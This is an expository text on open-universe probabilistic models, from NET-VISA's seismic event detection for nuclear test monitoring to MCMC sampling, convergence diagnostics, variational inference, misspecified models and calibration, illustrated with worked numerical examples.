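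The number of events follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 4.6 per hour. Each event has a time, a location, a depth and a magnitude, and sends out up to 14 types of wave. Each station has its own probability of detecting each type of wave, which depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance from the station. Each station also produces false arrivals, which follow a Poisson distribution with an average rate specific to that station. Given a day's arrivals, the program looks for the set of events that best explains them and counts any remaining arrivals as false.

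Because the model includes the probability of detection, a station that detects nothing also provides evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that five stations would each detect an explosion with probability 0.9, but only two report it. The three missed detections multiply the probability of that explosion by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. For a smaller explosion that each station would detect with probability 0.3, they multiply it by only 0.34. Traditional methods ignore this information because they locate an event using only the stations that detected it.

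The prior for the location combines two distributions:

density at a place = 0.999 × density based on past events + 0.001 × uniform density over the globe

Most earthquakes happen where earthquakes have happened before, so the first term helps to locate them. But a secret nuclear test could happen anywhere. Without the second term, a site far from any known earthquake would have a prior close to zero, which even strong evidence might not overcome. The second term keeps the prior at any place to at least a thousandth of what a uniform distribution would give.

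A factor of a thousand is small for an explosion that many stations detect. NET-VISA scores each event by the logarithm of how much better the arrivals fit with the event than without it, so a factor of a thousand equals 6.9 points. North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013 scored 821.5, and Russell reports that the program located it 0.75 kilometres from the tunnel entrance. But a faint event near New Zealand, linked to arrivals at only three stations, scored 16. A small test at a new site could therefore be a harder case.

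The program gives the single most probable set of events, rather than a posterior over all possible sets. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't fully Bayesian, but it allows a direct comparison with the older program. Giving only one set also hides some of the uncertainty. For the faint event near New Zealand, the posterior had more than one peak. The program reported the highest, and the analysts' location was near another, two degrees away.

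### How well NET-VISA works

Arora and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from two and a half months of data and then tested it on seven other days from 2009. They treated the analysts' corrected list of 832 events as the truth. The older program found 69.7 percent of these events and NET-VISA found 88.5 percent. NET-VISA therefore missed about 60 percent fewer events, without reporting more false ones. The comparison slightly favours NET-VISA, because the older program doesn't allow some of the stations to start a new event.

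The improvement was largest where information was scarce. When the stations that detected an event surrounded it on all sides, both programs found every event. When the stations all lay in roughly the same direction from the event, the older program found 48.8 percent and NET-VISA 77.0 percent. NET-VISA did worse on the few events between 400 and 600 kilometres deep, possibly because its prior gives all depths equal probability, even in regions known for deep earthquakes.

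The analysts can miss events too, so their list can't be treated as the truth. Arora and colleagues therefore compared both lists with regional ones, which draw on many more stations. Of the 132 events on a list for the continental United States, the analysts had found four and NET-VISA found 19. NET-VISA also found two events that weren't on the regional list. In Kazakhstan the analysts found 17 percent of the regional events and NET-VISA found 29 percent. In Japan both found only about 2 percent, and a sixth of NET-VISA's events there had no match on the regional list. Some of the events counted as false in the main test were therefore probably real.

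The treaty organisation's data centre also ran its own evaluation, using a stricter list of events and different rules for deciding when two events match. The table compares the results and includes a larger 2009 sample that Russell reports.

| Period | Events on the list | Found by the older program | Found by NET-VISA | Reduction in missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven test days in 2009 | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% | 62% |
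| 2009, magnitudes 3 to 4 | 27,294 | 72.6% | 88.9% | 59% |
| Three months in 2012 (data centre) | 7,898 | 75.0% | 86.3% | 45% |
| 27.5 hours after the Tohoku earthquake of 2011 (data centre) | 1,078 | 69.3% | 80.0% | 35% |

The reduction is smaller in the data centre's tests, partly because a few hundred of the events on its lists had too few automatic arrivals for either program to find. Leaving these events out raises the 45 percent reduction to 55 percent. NET-VISA does better in all four comparisons, but a 60 percent reduction is near the upper end of what users should expect.

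### From prototype to daily use

By the time *Unifying Logic and Probability* was published, the treaty organisation had announced that it would deploy NET-VISA as soon as possible. Deployment took several years, and the program began running alongside the older one in July 2017. Since January 2018, all the analysts have used it as a second source. They first correct the older program's list and then look at the additional events NET-VISA suggests.

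Arora (2019), in *Advances and Status of Generative Modeling for Network Processing at the CTBTO*, reports that this added 10 percent more events to the organisation's reviewed bulletin. In a later comparison of the 1,200 days before and after the change, the analysts' full list had 4.6 percent more events after it, or about seven more a day. The two figures are for different lists, so they don't contradict each other. The before-and-after comparison can't completely rule out other causes, such as a change in the number of earthquakes.

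In the year from July 2018, NET-VISA's own list contained 86 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin, against 70 percent for the older program. These figures are close to the data centre's results from 2012, so the advantage has lasted in daily use. However, more than half of the events NET-VISA reported were not in the bulletin. Some were real events too small to qualify, but analysts still have many to reject.

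As of 2024, the older program still produced the standard automatic list, and NET-VISA supplemented it. The treaty has not entered into force, and the monitoring network and data centre operate provisionally on behalf of 187 signatory states, according to CTBTO (2025).

Such systems are hard to build partly because they need so much computing time. Most open-universe models have far too many worlds to list, so software usually explores them with random sampling. Russell writes that general-purpose methods are still too slow and that most real applications need an algorithm designed for the problem. NET-VISA's search proposes events, adjusts them and deletes those that don't improve the explanation. In the original tests, a week of data took four and a half days to process on a single core. To keep up with the aftershocks of the Tohoku earthquake, the data centre needed a machine with 160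 cores.

### What somebody still has to write down

An open-universe model can infer an earthquake nobody had listed, but only because somebody has already described what earthquakes are like. The model leaves open how many objects exist and which ones they are, but fixes the types of object and how they behave. Another earthquake is therefore a known unknown for NET-VISA, since its possible worlds can contain any number of earthquakes.

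A missing type can lead an open-universe model to add objects that don't exist. After a seismic wave reaches a station, the shaking dies away unevenly, and the data centre's detection software often records the later peaks as new arrivals. Such peaks make up as many as half of all arrivals. Arora and colleagues found that they had to model them explicitly, because otherwise the program would explain many of them by adding earthquakes that never happened. The classifier that assigned a twig to one of its 54 taxa made a similar error, but an open-universe model can add as many wrong objects as it takes to explain the data.

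The model can classify an isolated signal from falling ice or a breaking wave as a false arrival, which gives some protection. But it treats false arrivals at different stations as independent, so if an unlisted source produced matching signals at several stations, the model would probably attribute them to an earthquake.

The description of a listed type can also be wrong. The Poisson distribution assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate. After the Tohoku earthquake, the rate of aftershocks in the immediate area was five times the normal rate for the whole Earth. The model was misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the data. The earthquake also raised the background noise, so stations could miss aftershocks they would normally detect. By 2019, the developers had added a model of real-time noise, which Arora credits with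 a 5 percent improvement in agreement with the analysts during large aftershock sequences. They had also added infrasound (very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere) and explosions in the ocean. In each case, people noticed what was missing and added it to the model.

It would be better if the program could find the missing parts itself. Russell calls this structure learning, which means generating new properties and dependencies from data. When he wrote, researchers knew little about how to do it with a practical amount of computing.

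Researchers have made more progress with the number of objects. A BLOG model needs a prior for this number, which can be hard to choose. The citation model, for example, assumes about a thousand researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Carbonetto and colleagues extend BLOG with nonparametric methods, which let the number grow with the data instead of requiring a fixed prior on it. Their example is a box of Smarties with an unknown number of colours. As someone draws more sweets, most colours repeat, but the model always assigns some probability to a colour that hasn't appeared yet. It can do this because its designers have already specified a distribution over all possible colours. If the sweets also differed in flavour, the model could not represent the difference until somebody added flavour to it.

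## What does random sampling add to the uncertainty of an answer?

An open-universe model that matches citations to papers has 115,975 possible groupings for ten citations and about 52 trillion for twenty. Milch and Russell (2006), in *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures*, tested their software on sets of 295 to 514 citations. Bayes' rule divides by a sum over every hypothesis, and for sets that large no computer could calculate the sum one grouping at a time. Programs therefore approximate the answer, some by turning the problem into one of optimisation and others by using random sampling, also known as Monte Carlo.

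### Averages in place of sums

Suppose a program can draw worlds at random from the posterior. To estimate the probability of an event, it counts the share of sampled worlds in which the event happens. If the true probability is p and the N samples are independent, the typical distance between the estimate and p is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

For a probability of 0.01 and 10,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.001, or 10 percent of the value. One run might give 0.009 and the next 0.011. Reducing the error to 1 percent takes a million samples, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

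The number of possible worlds does not appear in the formula, so sampling can work even when there are infinitely many. It works less well for rare events. If an event has probability 0.0001, a run of 10,000 samples contains it once on average, but 37 percent of such runs never contain it and so give an estimate of zero.

The formula assumes that the program can draw samples from the posterior, which is usually the hard part. A simple method is to generate worlds from the prior and discard those that conflict with the observations. In the burglar alarm example, Mary calls with probability 0.196, so if the observation is that she called, the program would discard about four worlds in five. If the observation were the exact text of 300 citations, the program would discard practically all the worlds it generated.

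### Propose, compare, accept or reject

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from a world that fits the observations and changes it a little at a time. One widely used version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, repeats three steps:

1. **Propose.** Make a random change to the current world.
2. **Compare.** Divide the new world's prior times likelihood by the current world's.
3. **Accept or reject.** If the ratio is at least 1, move to the new world. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, or else stay and count the current world again.

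The urn that holds one, two or three balls has produced two blue draws, and the products of prior and likelihood for those counts were 12/72, 9/72 and 8/72. If the program always proposes one of the other two ball counts with equal probability, the ratio for a move from one ball to three is 8/12, so the program accepts the move two times in three. The ratio for the reverse move is 12/8, so the program always accepts it.

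In the long run, the chain spends 12/29 of its time at one ball and 8/29 at three, which are the posterior probabilities. With these shares, the chain moves from one ball to three as often as from three to one, since 12/29 × 1/2 × 2/3 and 8/29 × 1/2 × 1 both equal 4/29. The program never has to add up the products, which nobody can do for a large model.

If the program proposes some changes more often than their reverses, the ratio needs a correction. With p for prior times likelihood and q for the chance of proposing a move, the full rule is:

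acceptance probability = min(1, [p(new) × q(new → current)] / [p(current) × q(current → new)])

Successive worlds resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent samples. According to *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (Vats and Knudson, 2018), the variance of an average is often much larger for a Markov chain than for the same number of independent samples. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. If 10,000 steps carry only as much information as 500 independent samples, the standard error of the 0.01 estimate rises from 10 to about 45 percent of the estimate.

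### When a proposal adds an object

A world with one more earthquake also has an extra time, location, depth and magnitude, and this change in the number of variables causes a problem for the comparison in step 2. Location is continuous, so it has a probability density, measured for example in probability per kilometre. The densities of a world with two earthquakes and a world with three would therefore have different units, and switching from kilometres to metres would change their ratio by a factor of a thousand.

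Green's reversible jump method solves this by pairing every move that adds an object with one that removes it. *Beyond trans-dimensional RJMCMC with a case study in impulsive data modeling* (2017) lists the usual pairs as birth and death, and split and merge. In a birth, the program draws the new object's properties at random, and the acceptance ratio divides by the density of that draw, so the units cancel. The ratio also includes the prior probability of having one more object and the chances of attempting the birth and the matching death, as the formula in *Learned proposals in trans-dimensional inference are optimal at equilibrium, not during assembly* (2026) shows. A split calculates new properties from old ones, which can require a further factor (a Jacobian) to account for how much the calculation stretches the range of values.

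Reversibility is easy to break by accident. Milch and Russell describe a program that, whenever it splits a group of citations, assigns some of them to the lowest-numbered paper without citations. Suppose it merges paper 7 into paper 3 while paper 1 has no citations. A later split would assign citations to paper 1 instead of paper 7, so the program cannot undo the merge, and the acceptance rule gives the merge a probability of zero. Their software avoids the problem by leaving such papers unnumbered.

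Even a correct birth move may rarely succeed. Suppose an earthquake could be anywhere along a 100-kilometre fault, but the data fit only one kilometre of it. A program that draws locations evenly along the fault will hit that kilometre once in a hundred tries on average. *Fast Bayesian Deconvolution using Simple Reversible Jump Moves* (2020) reports that programs rarely accept such jumps when the posterior is sharp. It proposes running more chains on flattened versions of the posterior, where births succeed more often, and letting the chains exchange worlds.

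### Gibbs sampling in an open universe

The software for BLOG, the open-universe language, originally proposed new values for a variable without considering the observations that depend on it, so it wasted many proposals on values that fitted those observations badly. Gibbs sampling avoids this by calculating a weight for every possible value, taking the observations into account, and then choosing a value with probability proportional to its weight, so it never rejects a move.

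In an open universe, however, changing one variable can change which others exist. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an aircraft on a radar screen. Only a helicopter has a rotor length, which affects whether the radar shows a characteristic flash. A program whose current world contains a plane therefore has no rotor length to use and can't calculate the weight for "helicopter".

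Their method first reduces the world to the variables that exist for every aircraft type. It then builds one complete world for each type, drawing a rotor length for the helicopter, and chooses between these worlds using weights that include a correction for the number of variables in each. This works only for variables with a finite list of values, and the software uses the older method for the rest.

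Arora and colleagues ran each test 20 times with different random seeds. On a standard network of 37 variables, the new sampler's estimates varied less after two seconds than the old sampler's did after 40. Part of this gain came from a better compiler, but even with the same compiler, the old sampler needed more than 15 seconds to match that. On the radar model, the new sampler reached the correct probability in under a second, while the old one was still far off after 30 seconds. On an urn model with balls of unknown weight, the whole improvement came from the compiler, because weight is a continuous variable.

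General-purpose software can also be slower. Milch and Russell found that their engine took 60 to 99 seconds to run 10,000 steps of citation matching, about five times as long as a program written for that task, and that the two were similarly accurate.

### Three kinds of error

The exact posterior probability that the urn holds one ball is 41.4 percent. But suppose the urn could have held any number of balls up to ten, with equal probability, and the model wrongly allowed for at most three.

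| Kind of error | In the urn example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the world | Two blue draws leave several ball counts possible | More informative observations |
| Sampling error | The estimate varies by about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 independent samples, and by 0.05 with a million | More computation |
| Model error | The correct probability is 15.5 percent, 26 points lower | A better model |

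With a million samples, the program could report 41.4 percent with a margin of 0.05 percentage points. That margin would correctly measure the sampling error, but a reader could easily mistake it for the accuracy of the answer.

Taking more samples doesn't correct a faulty sampling method. In *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming*, Wu, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) imagine a student who is equally likely to come from the United States, where grades go up to 4, or India, where they go up to 10. In each country, 1 percent of students get exactly the top grade, and the rest are spread evenly across the scale. The student's grade is exactly 4.0. An Indian student has zero probability of getting any particular grade below 10, so the student must be American.

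A standard sampler weights each American sample by 0.01, a probability, and each Indian sample by 0.099, a density. Because it treats the two as the same kind of number, its estimate converges to 91 percent for India. Wu and colleagues' corrected method counts how many densities went into each weight and keeps only the samples with the fewest densities.

### A chain that looks settled

In theory, an MCMC chain gives the right answer if it runs long enough, but when the posterior has two separate peaks, that can take far longer than anyone will wait. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, use a test case with two equal peaks at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Halfway between them, the density is about three ten-millionths of its height at either peak, so a chain that moves in small steps will almost never cross from one peak to the other.

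Suppose we want to estimate the probability that the value is positive, which is 50 percent. A chain that starts in the right-hand peak samples that peak thoroughly and its averages stabilize, but its estimate is 100 percent. The standard error calculated from its samples is zero because every sample is positive.

The usual safeguard is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them. The most common diagnostic, R-hat, is approximately

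R-hat = √(1 + variance between the chains' averages / average variance within the chains)

If two chains occupy different peaks in this example, the variance between their averages is 0.5 and the variance within each is 0.008, so R-hat is about 8. A value close to 1 means that the chains agree, but R-hat is also close to 1 if both chains are in the same peak.

*Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) shows this failure with four chains stuck in one peak. R-hat falsely indicated convergence, but a tool that also used the formula for the posterior density revealed that the chains had missed 88 percent of the distribution.

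Widely spread starting points help show whether a sampler is moving between peaks. *The Traceplot Thickens* (2024) starts seven chains at points from −6 to 6 on a distribution with peaks at −3 and 3, and the standard diagnostics correctly distinguish a sampler that crosses between the peaks from one that mostly doesn't. This case is easier because the locations of the peaks are known in advance. If only one starting point in ten leads to a second peak, eight random starts will all miss it 43 percent of the time.

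R-hat can also be too lenient when there is only one peak. Vats and Knudson sampled 100 papers and found that 43 accepted any value up to 1.1. They show that this threshold corresponds to about five independent samples per chain, and that even a threshold of 1.01 corresponds to only about 50. Four chains would then give about 200 independent samples, and the estimate of 0.01 would have a standard error of about 70 percent of its value.

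When chains disagree, a single R-hat doesn't show whether they have reached separate peaks or are all exploring badly. Gu and colleagues therefore calculate R-hat for every pair of chains and link the pairs that agree. Two linked groups suggest two peaks, while a chain without links may have reached a separate peak or failed to explore properly. The method needs at least two chains in a peak to confirm it, and it can't detect a peak that no chain has visited. The number of chains in each group also doesn't give the peaks' probabilities. If five of eight chains start near the right-hand peak and stay there, pooling all eight gives that peak a probability of 62.5 percent instead of 50.

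### Cheaper steps

Each MCMC step compares two nearly identical worlds, so most of the calculation doesn't need repeating. *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues, 2026) describes a general way to reuse earlier calculations. The software translates a probabilistic program into an ordinary one that calculates the density of a given world, then converts that program into a version that stores intermediate results and recalculates only what a change affects. If a program sorts 500 points into clusters and moves one point, only that point's contribution needs recalculating. Clusters have permanent names instead of consecutive numbers, so the program can delete one without renumbering the rest.

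Zaiser and colleagues timed 16 kinds of move in six models. They compared their prototype with full recalculation and with Gen, an established system that also reuses results. Four of the moves show the range (times are medians in milliseconds):

| Move | Prototype | Full recalculation | Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove an empty cluster (200 points) | 0.238 | 2.35 | 3.61 |
| Reassign a point when the number of clusters has no limit (200 points) | 0.183 | 6.64 | 5.14 |
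| Change whether one point counts as an outlier (1,000 points) | 0.017 | 3.06 | 0.010 |
| Change the parameters of a fitted line (1,000 points) | 5.93 | 3.05 | 1.77 |

The prototype was faster than full recalculation on 14 of the 16 moves, but slower than Gen on ten. Its advantage over Gen was greatest where objects appear and disappear. It was also the only system whose time per move grew as slowly as it should with dataset size on every move tested. When a change affects every data point, as in the last row, the prototype has nothing to reuse and its bookkeeping only adds time. Long programs of many quick operations don't benefit either.

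The researchers also found that Gen sometimes calculated wrong densities without any warning. They therefore proved their own two translation steps correct separately.

Making each step ten times faster allows ten times as many steps in the same time, which reduces the sampling error to about a third. But a chain stuck in one peak of the distribution would still be very unlikely to leave it.

### Bounds without sampling

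*Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) describes an algorithm that doesn't use sampling. The user supplies logical rules and limits on averages or probabilities. The algorithm looks for an algebraic proof that a claim contradicts them, using the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. By ruling out claims this way, it finds bounds that hold for every probability distribution consistent with the rules and limits.

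One of their examples has a rule that if two people are in a love triangle with a third, the two are at war with probability at least 0.75. If Antony and each other person are in such a triangle with Cleopatra, then he is at war with any given person with probability at least 0.75, including people nobody has listed. The rule mentions three people and the rules don't distinguish between unlisted people, so three stand-in names are enough to represent all of them.

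The running time is polynomial in the numbers of named objects, rules and relations per rule, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of them. This holds only if there are fixed limits on how many variables a rule may contain and on the degree of the proof, which is roughly how many quantities it may multiply together. Polynomial time can still be long. With 100 named objects, a rule with three variables has up to about a million versions to check, and a rule with five has up to about 13 billion. The paper proves the result and works through small examples, but reports no running times.

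The degree a problem needs is not known in advance. If the degree limit is too low, the algorithm may miss a contradiction and give a looser bound than the rules imply. For some problems, the necessary degree grows with the number of variables, which makes the running time exponential. Ge and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Dagum and Luby that even approximate inference is NP-hard, so probably no method, including theirs, is fast on every model.

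The answers are also less precise than a posterior. If 20 percent of a population have a heart rate of at least 100 and everyone else has a rate of at least 60, the method proves that the average is at least 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68. The actual average could be 68 or 90.

The method also can't express independence. Suppose two monitoring stations each miss an explosion with probability 0.1. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.01. Without that assumption, the probability that both miss it could be anything from 0 to 0.1. NET-VISA multiplies such probabilities across many stations, so this method could not reproduce its calculations.

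## What does variational inference do to uncertainty?

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. The user chooses a family of distributions, such as bell curves, and a program looks for the member closest to the posterior. This works for models with millions of variables and is usually much faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior. But if no member of the family matches the posterior, some error remains however long the program runs.

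### The lower bound

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p over the same hypotheses, it is

KL(q || p) = sum of q(h) × log₂[q(h) / p(h)] over every hypothesis h

It is zero if q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p usually changes the value.

A program can't calculate the divergence from q to the posterior directly, because it doesn't know the posterior. It relies instead on an identity that *Nonparametric variational inference* (2012) gives for data d:

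log₂ P(d) = bound + KL(q || posterior)

bound = sum of q(h) × log₂[P(h) × P(d | h) / q(h)]

P(d) is the sum that Bayes' rule divides by, so the prior times the likelihood equals P(d) times the posterior. Substituting this into the bound gives log₂ P(d) minus the divergence, which proves the identity.

Since P(d) doesn't depend on q, raising the bound by one bit lowers the divergence by one bit. The divergence is never negative, so the bound never exceeds log₂ P(d), the "log evidence". Researchers therefore call the bound the evidence lower bound. It uses prior times likelihood without normalizing it, so the program never needs the sum over all hypotheses.

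The urn that produced two blue draws is small enough to check this by hand. The log evidence is log₂(29/72), or −1.312.

| q for one, two and three balls | Bound | KL to the posterior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | −2.585 | 1.273 | −1.312 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.333 | 0.021 | −1.312 |
| 12/29, 9/29, 8/29 (the posterior) | −1.312 | 0 | −1.312 |

The bound also equals the average log-likelihood under q minus the divergence from q to the prior, so maximising it favours a q that fits the data and stays close to the prior.

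### Gradients and autoencoders

In a neural network, a hypothesis is one setting of all the weights. A common choice of q gives each weight its own bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The program improves these numbers by following the gradient, which is the rate at which the bound changes with each one. Calculating the gradient exactly would require every training example and an average over all possible weights, so programs estimate it from a small random batch of examples and a random draw of the weights.

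A random draw doesn't show how the result would change if μ or σ were different. The reparameterisation step, which *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) credits to Kingma and Welling, solves this by writing the weight as

weight = μ + σ × ε

where ε comes from a standard bell curve that doesn't depend on μ or σ. If μ is 2, σ is 0.5 and ε is 1.2, the weight is 2.6. Raising μ by 0.1 would make it 2.7, and raising σ by 0.1 would make it 2.72. The program can now calculate the effect of each change with ordinary calculus.

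Kingma and Welling's variational autoencoder applies this step to images. It assumes that each image comes from a short list of hidden numbers, called a code. A decoder network turns a code into a distribution over images. An encoder network takes an image and outputs a bell curve for each number in its code. Training adjusts both networks to raise the bound. The encoder can then process a new image in one pass, without a separate optimisation. It will output a code for any image, such as one of a twig, even if it was trained on nothing similar.

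### Why the variance comes out at 0.19

The most common simplification in variational inference, called mean-field, treats the quantities in a posterior as independent even when they are correlated, as the slope and height of a fitted line can be. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that if the posterior is a multivariate bell curve, the best approximation using independent bell curves has the right means, but its variances are too small whenever the quantities are correlated.

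With two quantities, the reported variance of the first is a − b²/c, where a and c are the true variances and b is the covariance. *LR-GLM* (2019) derives the same formula for a related approximation. Here the formula gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is the variance of one quantity when the other is known. A 95 percent interval based on this variance extends 0.85 on either side of the mean instead of 1.96, so it contains the true value only about 61 percent of the time.

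The error comes from the direction of the divergence. KL(q || p) is an average over q, so it heavily penalises a q that puts probability where p is close to zero, but has no comparable penalty for a q that misses places where p is high. With a correlation of 0.9, the two quantities tend to rise and fall together, and the posterior density at (1, 1) is about 13,000 times that at (1, −1). Independent bell curves with the correct variances would give these two points the same density. Their divergence from the posterior is 5.0 bits, compared with 1.2 bits for the curves with variance 0.19.

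The same tendency appears when a posterior has two peaks. In the test case with equal peaks at −0.5 and 0.5, a bell curve over one peak has a divergence of 1 bit, while a wide one with the correct overall variance has a divergence of about 7 bits. Variational inference with a single bell curve would therefore fit one peak and give almost no probability to the other.

Minimizing the opposite direction, KL(p || q), would give both quantities their correct variance of 1, but it would also give substantial probability to combinations like (1, −1). Calculating KL(p || q) requires averages over the posterior, which the program can't compute.

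Some results are better. If the number of quantities grows while every pair keeps a correlation of 0.9, the reported variances fall to 0.1, but Margossian and Saul show that the error in entropy per quantity disappears. In their tests on posteriors that weren't bell curves, some variances came out too large, though variances were still too small on average. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) finds that, for a broad class of models, estimates of the quantities themselves lose no accuracy in the limit of large samples.

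More flexible families of distributions reduce the problem. A bell curve that includes the correlation would match the example exactly, but for a million weights it would need about 500 billion variances and covariances. Options with fewer parameters include mixtures of several bell curves and dependence within small groups of variables. *Variational Inference* (2016) also mentions correcting the variances afterwards. All of these bring q closer to the posterior, which helps only if the posterior is sound.

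### Certain and wrong

Suppose 30 percent of the insects in a stream are mayflies, but a biologist's model allows only two possibilities, 20 percent or 50 percent, with equal prior probability. Her model is misspecified because neither value is right. If she catches 100 insects and 30 are mayflies, the posterior odds are about 224 to 1 in favour of 20 percent, a probability of 99.6 percent. If she catches 1,000 insects and 300 are mayflies, the odds are about 10²³ to 1.

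Here the posterior concentrates on the member of the model closest to the truth, as measured by KL(truth || model). The divergence is 0.04 bits per insect for 20 percent and 0.12 bits for 50 percent, and the difference adds up with every insect, so the biologist would end up practically certain of 20 percent, which is wrong. She would also put the chance that a net of ten insects contains no mayflies at 10.7 percent, when it is really 2.8 percent.

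Inference can fail to settle even on the closest member, although settling there is often treated as the worst that can happen. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found such a case. They generated each data point with a coin toss. After heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around zero. After tails, x and y were both exactly zero. They then fitted curves with a model that assumed the same amount of noise everywhere.

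The flat line y = 0 is both the best available curve and the simplest. About half of the points lie exactly on it, which should make it easy to find. Instead, as the data increased, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated models that predicted y badly. The same method did well when trained without the points at zero.

Averaging over many curves causes the trouble. If all of them pass close to zero at x = 0 but differ elsewhere, their average prediction is narrow at x = 0 and wide everywhere else. This matches the uneven noise better than any one curve in the model can, so the average gets a better likelihood score even though its guesses for y are worse. Grünwald and van Ommen show the effect by experiment rather than proof, and say more study is needed to learn whether it happens with real data. In a related test with a single large model, the posterior recovered, but only with far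 more data than a correct model would need.

Their remedy is a generalised, or tempered, posterior:

posterior ∝ P(h) × P(d | h)^η

An exponent η of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and 0 leaves the prior unchanged. SafeBayes chooses η by checking how well the posterior predicts each new data point. In an example with polynomial curves, it chose about 0.4, and the predictions became good again. Treating η as one more unknown in Bayes' rule did not work nearly as well.

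Tempering helps the biologist less. With an η of 0.4, her posterior probability for 20 percent after 100 insects falls from 99.6 to 90 percent, but after 1,000 insects she is practically certain again. When every option is wrong, a fixed exponent only delays false certainty. Other repairs change the measure of fit. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites some work that replaces the KL divergence with another divergence and some that conditions on only part of the data.

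Neural networks often benefit from the opposite adjustment, an exponent above 1, which sharpens the posterior. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) concludes from it that maximising the standard bound isn't enough to produce reliable probabilities. Since the best exponent may be above or below 1, users have to find it by testing predictions.

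### Calibration when the data change

A classifier is calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. To measure this, researchers group predictions by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. If a classifier labels 100 images with 90 percent confidence and gets 70 right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

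A low calibration error doesn't make a system useful. If half of all larvae are *Calineuria*, a program that always predicts "50 percent" has a calibration error of zero. The calibration error also depends on how researchers group the predictions. Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, carried out the first large comparison of calibration under distribution shift. They trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. Among the methods they compared were:

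- **Temperature scaling**, which adjusts a network's confidence by a constant chosen on held-out data.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions.
- **Ensembles** of ten separately trained networks.
- **Variational inference**, either in layers throughout the network or only in the last one.

The table gives calibration error across all distorted versions of two image collections, CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distorted versions exceeded.

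| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
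| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortion increased, and good calibration on ordinary test images usually did not extend to distorted ones. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the advantage of ensembles probably doesn't come from size alone.

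Variational inference had mixed results. On handwritten digits, it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but the best Brier scores under heavy distortion. On CIFAR-10, it halved the ordinary network's median error, although only one layer in each block of the network used it. It was difficult to get working on ImageNet and performed poorly throughout on advertising-click data.

Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others that were not in the training data. Even the best method, an ensemble, was right less than 65 percent of the time when its confidence was at least 90 percent.

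### House numbers that look more likely than photographs

The classifiers in that study estimate the probability of a label given an image, whereas a generative model estimates the probability of the image itself. One would expect that probability to be low for a twig, like the tiny sum in the scrap-of-leaf example.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow, a generative network that can calculate an image's density exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. The score is in bits per dimension, and a lower score means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so Glow gave the unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood by about 3,300 bits per image.

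A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than new pictures of clothing. Variational autoencoders and a third type of generative model had the same problem. The problem was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. The reverse did not occur when a model was trained on house numbers, as it did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

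This can happen even when a model is perfect. Suppose a biased coin lands heads with a probability of 0.6. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so the coin will practically never land heads 100 times in a row.

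In general, if data come from a distribution r, their average log-likelihood under a model p is

average log₂ p = −KL(r || p) − entropy of r

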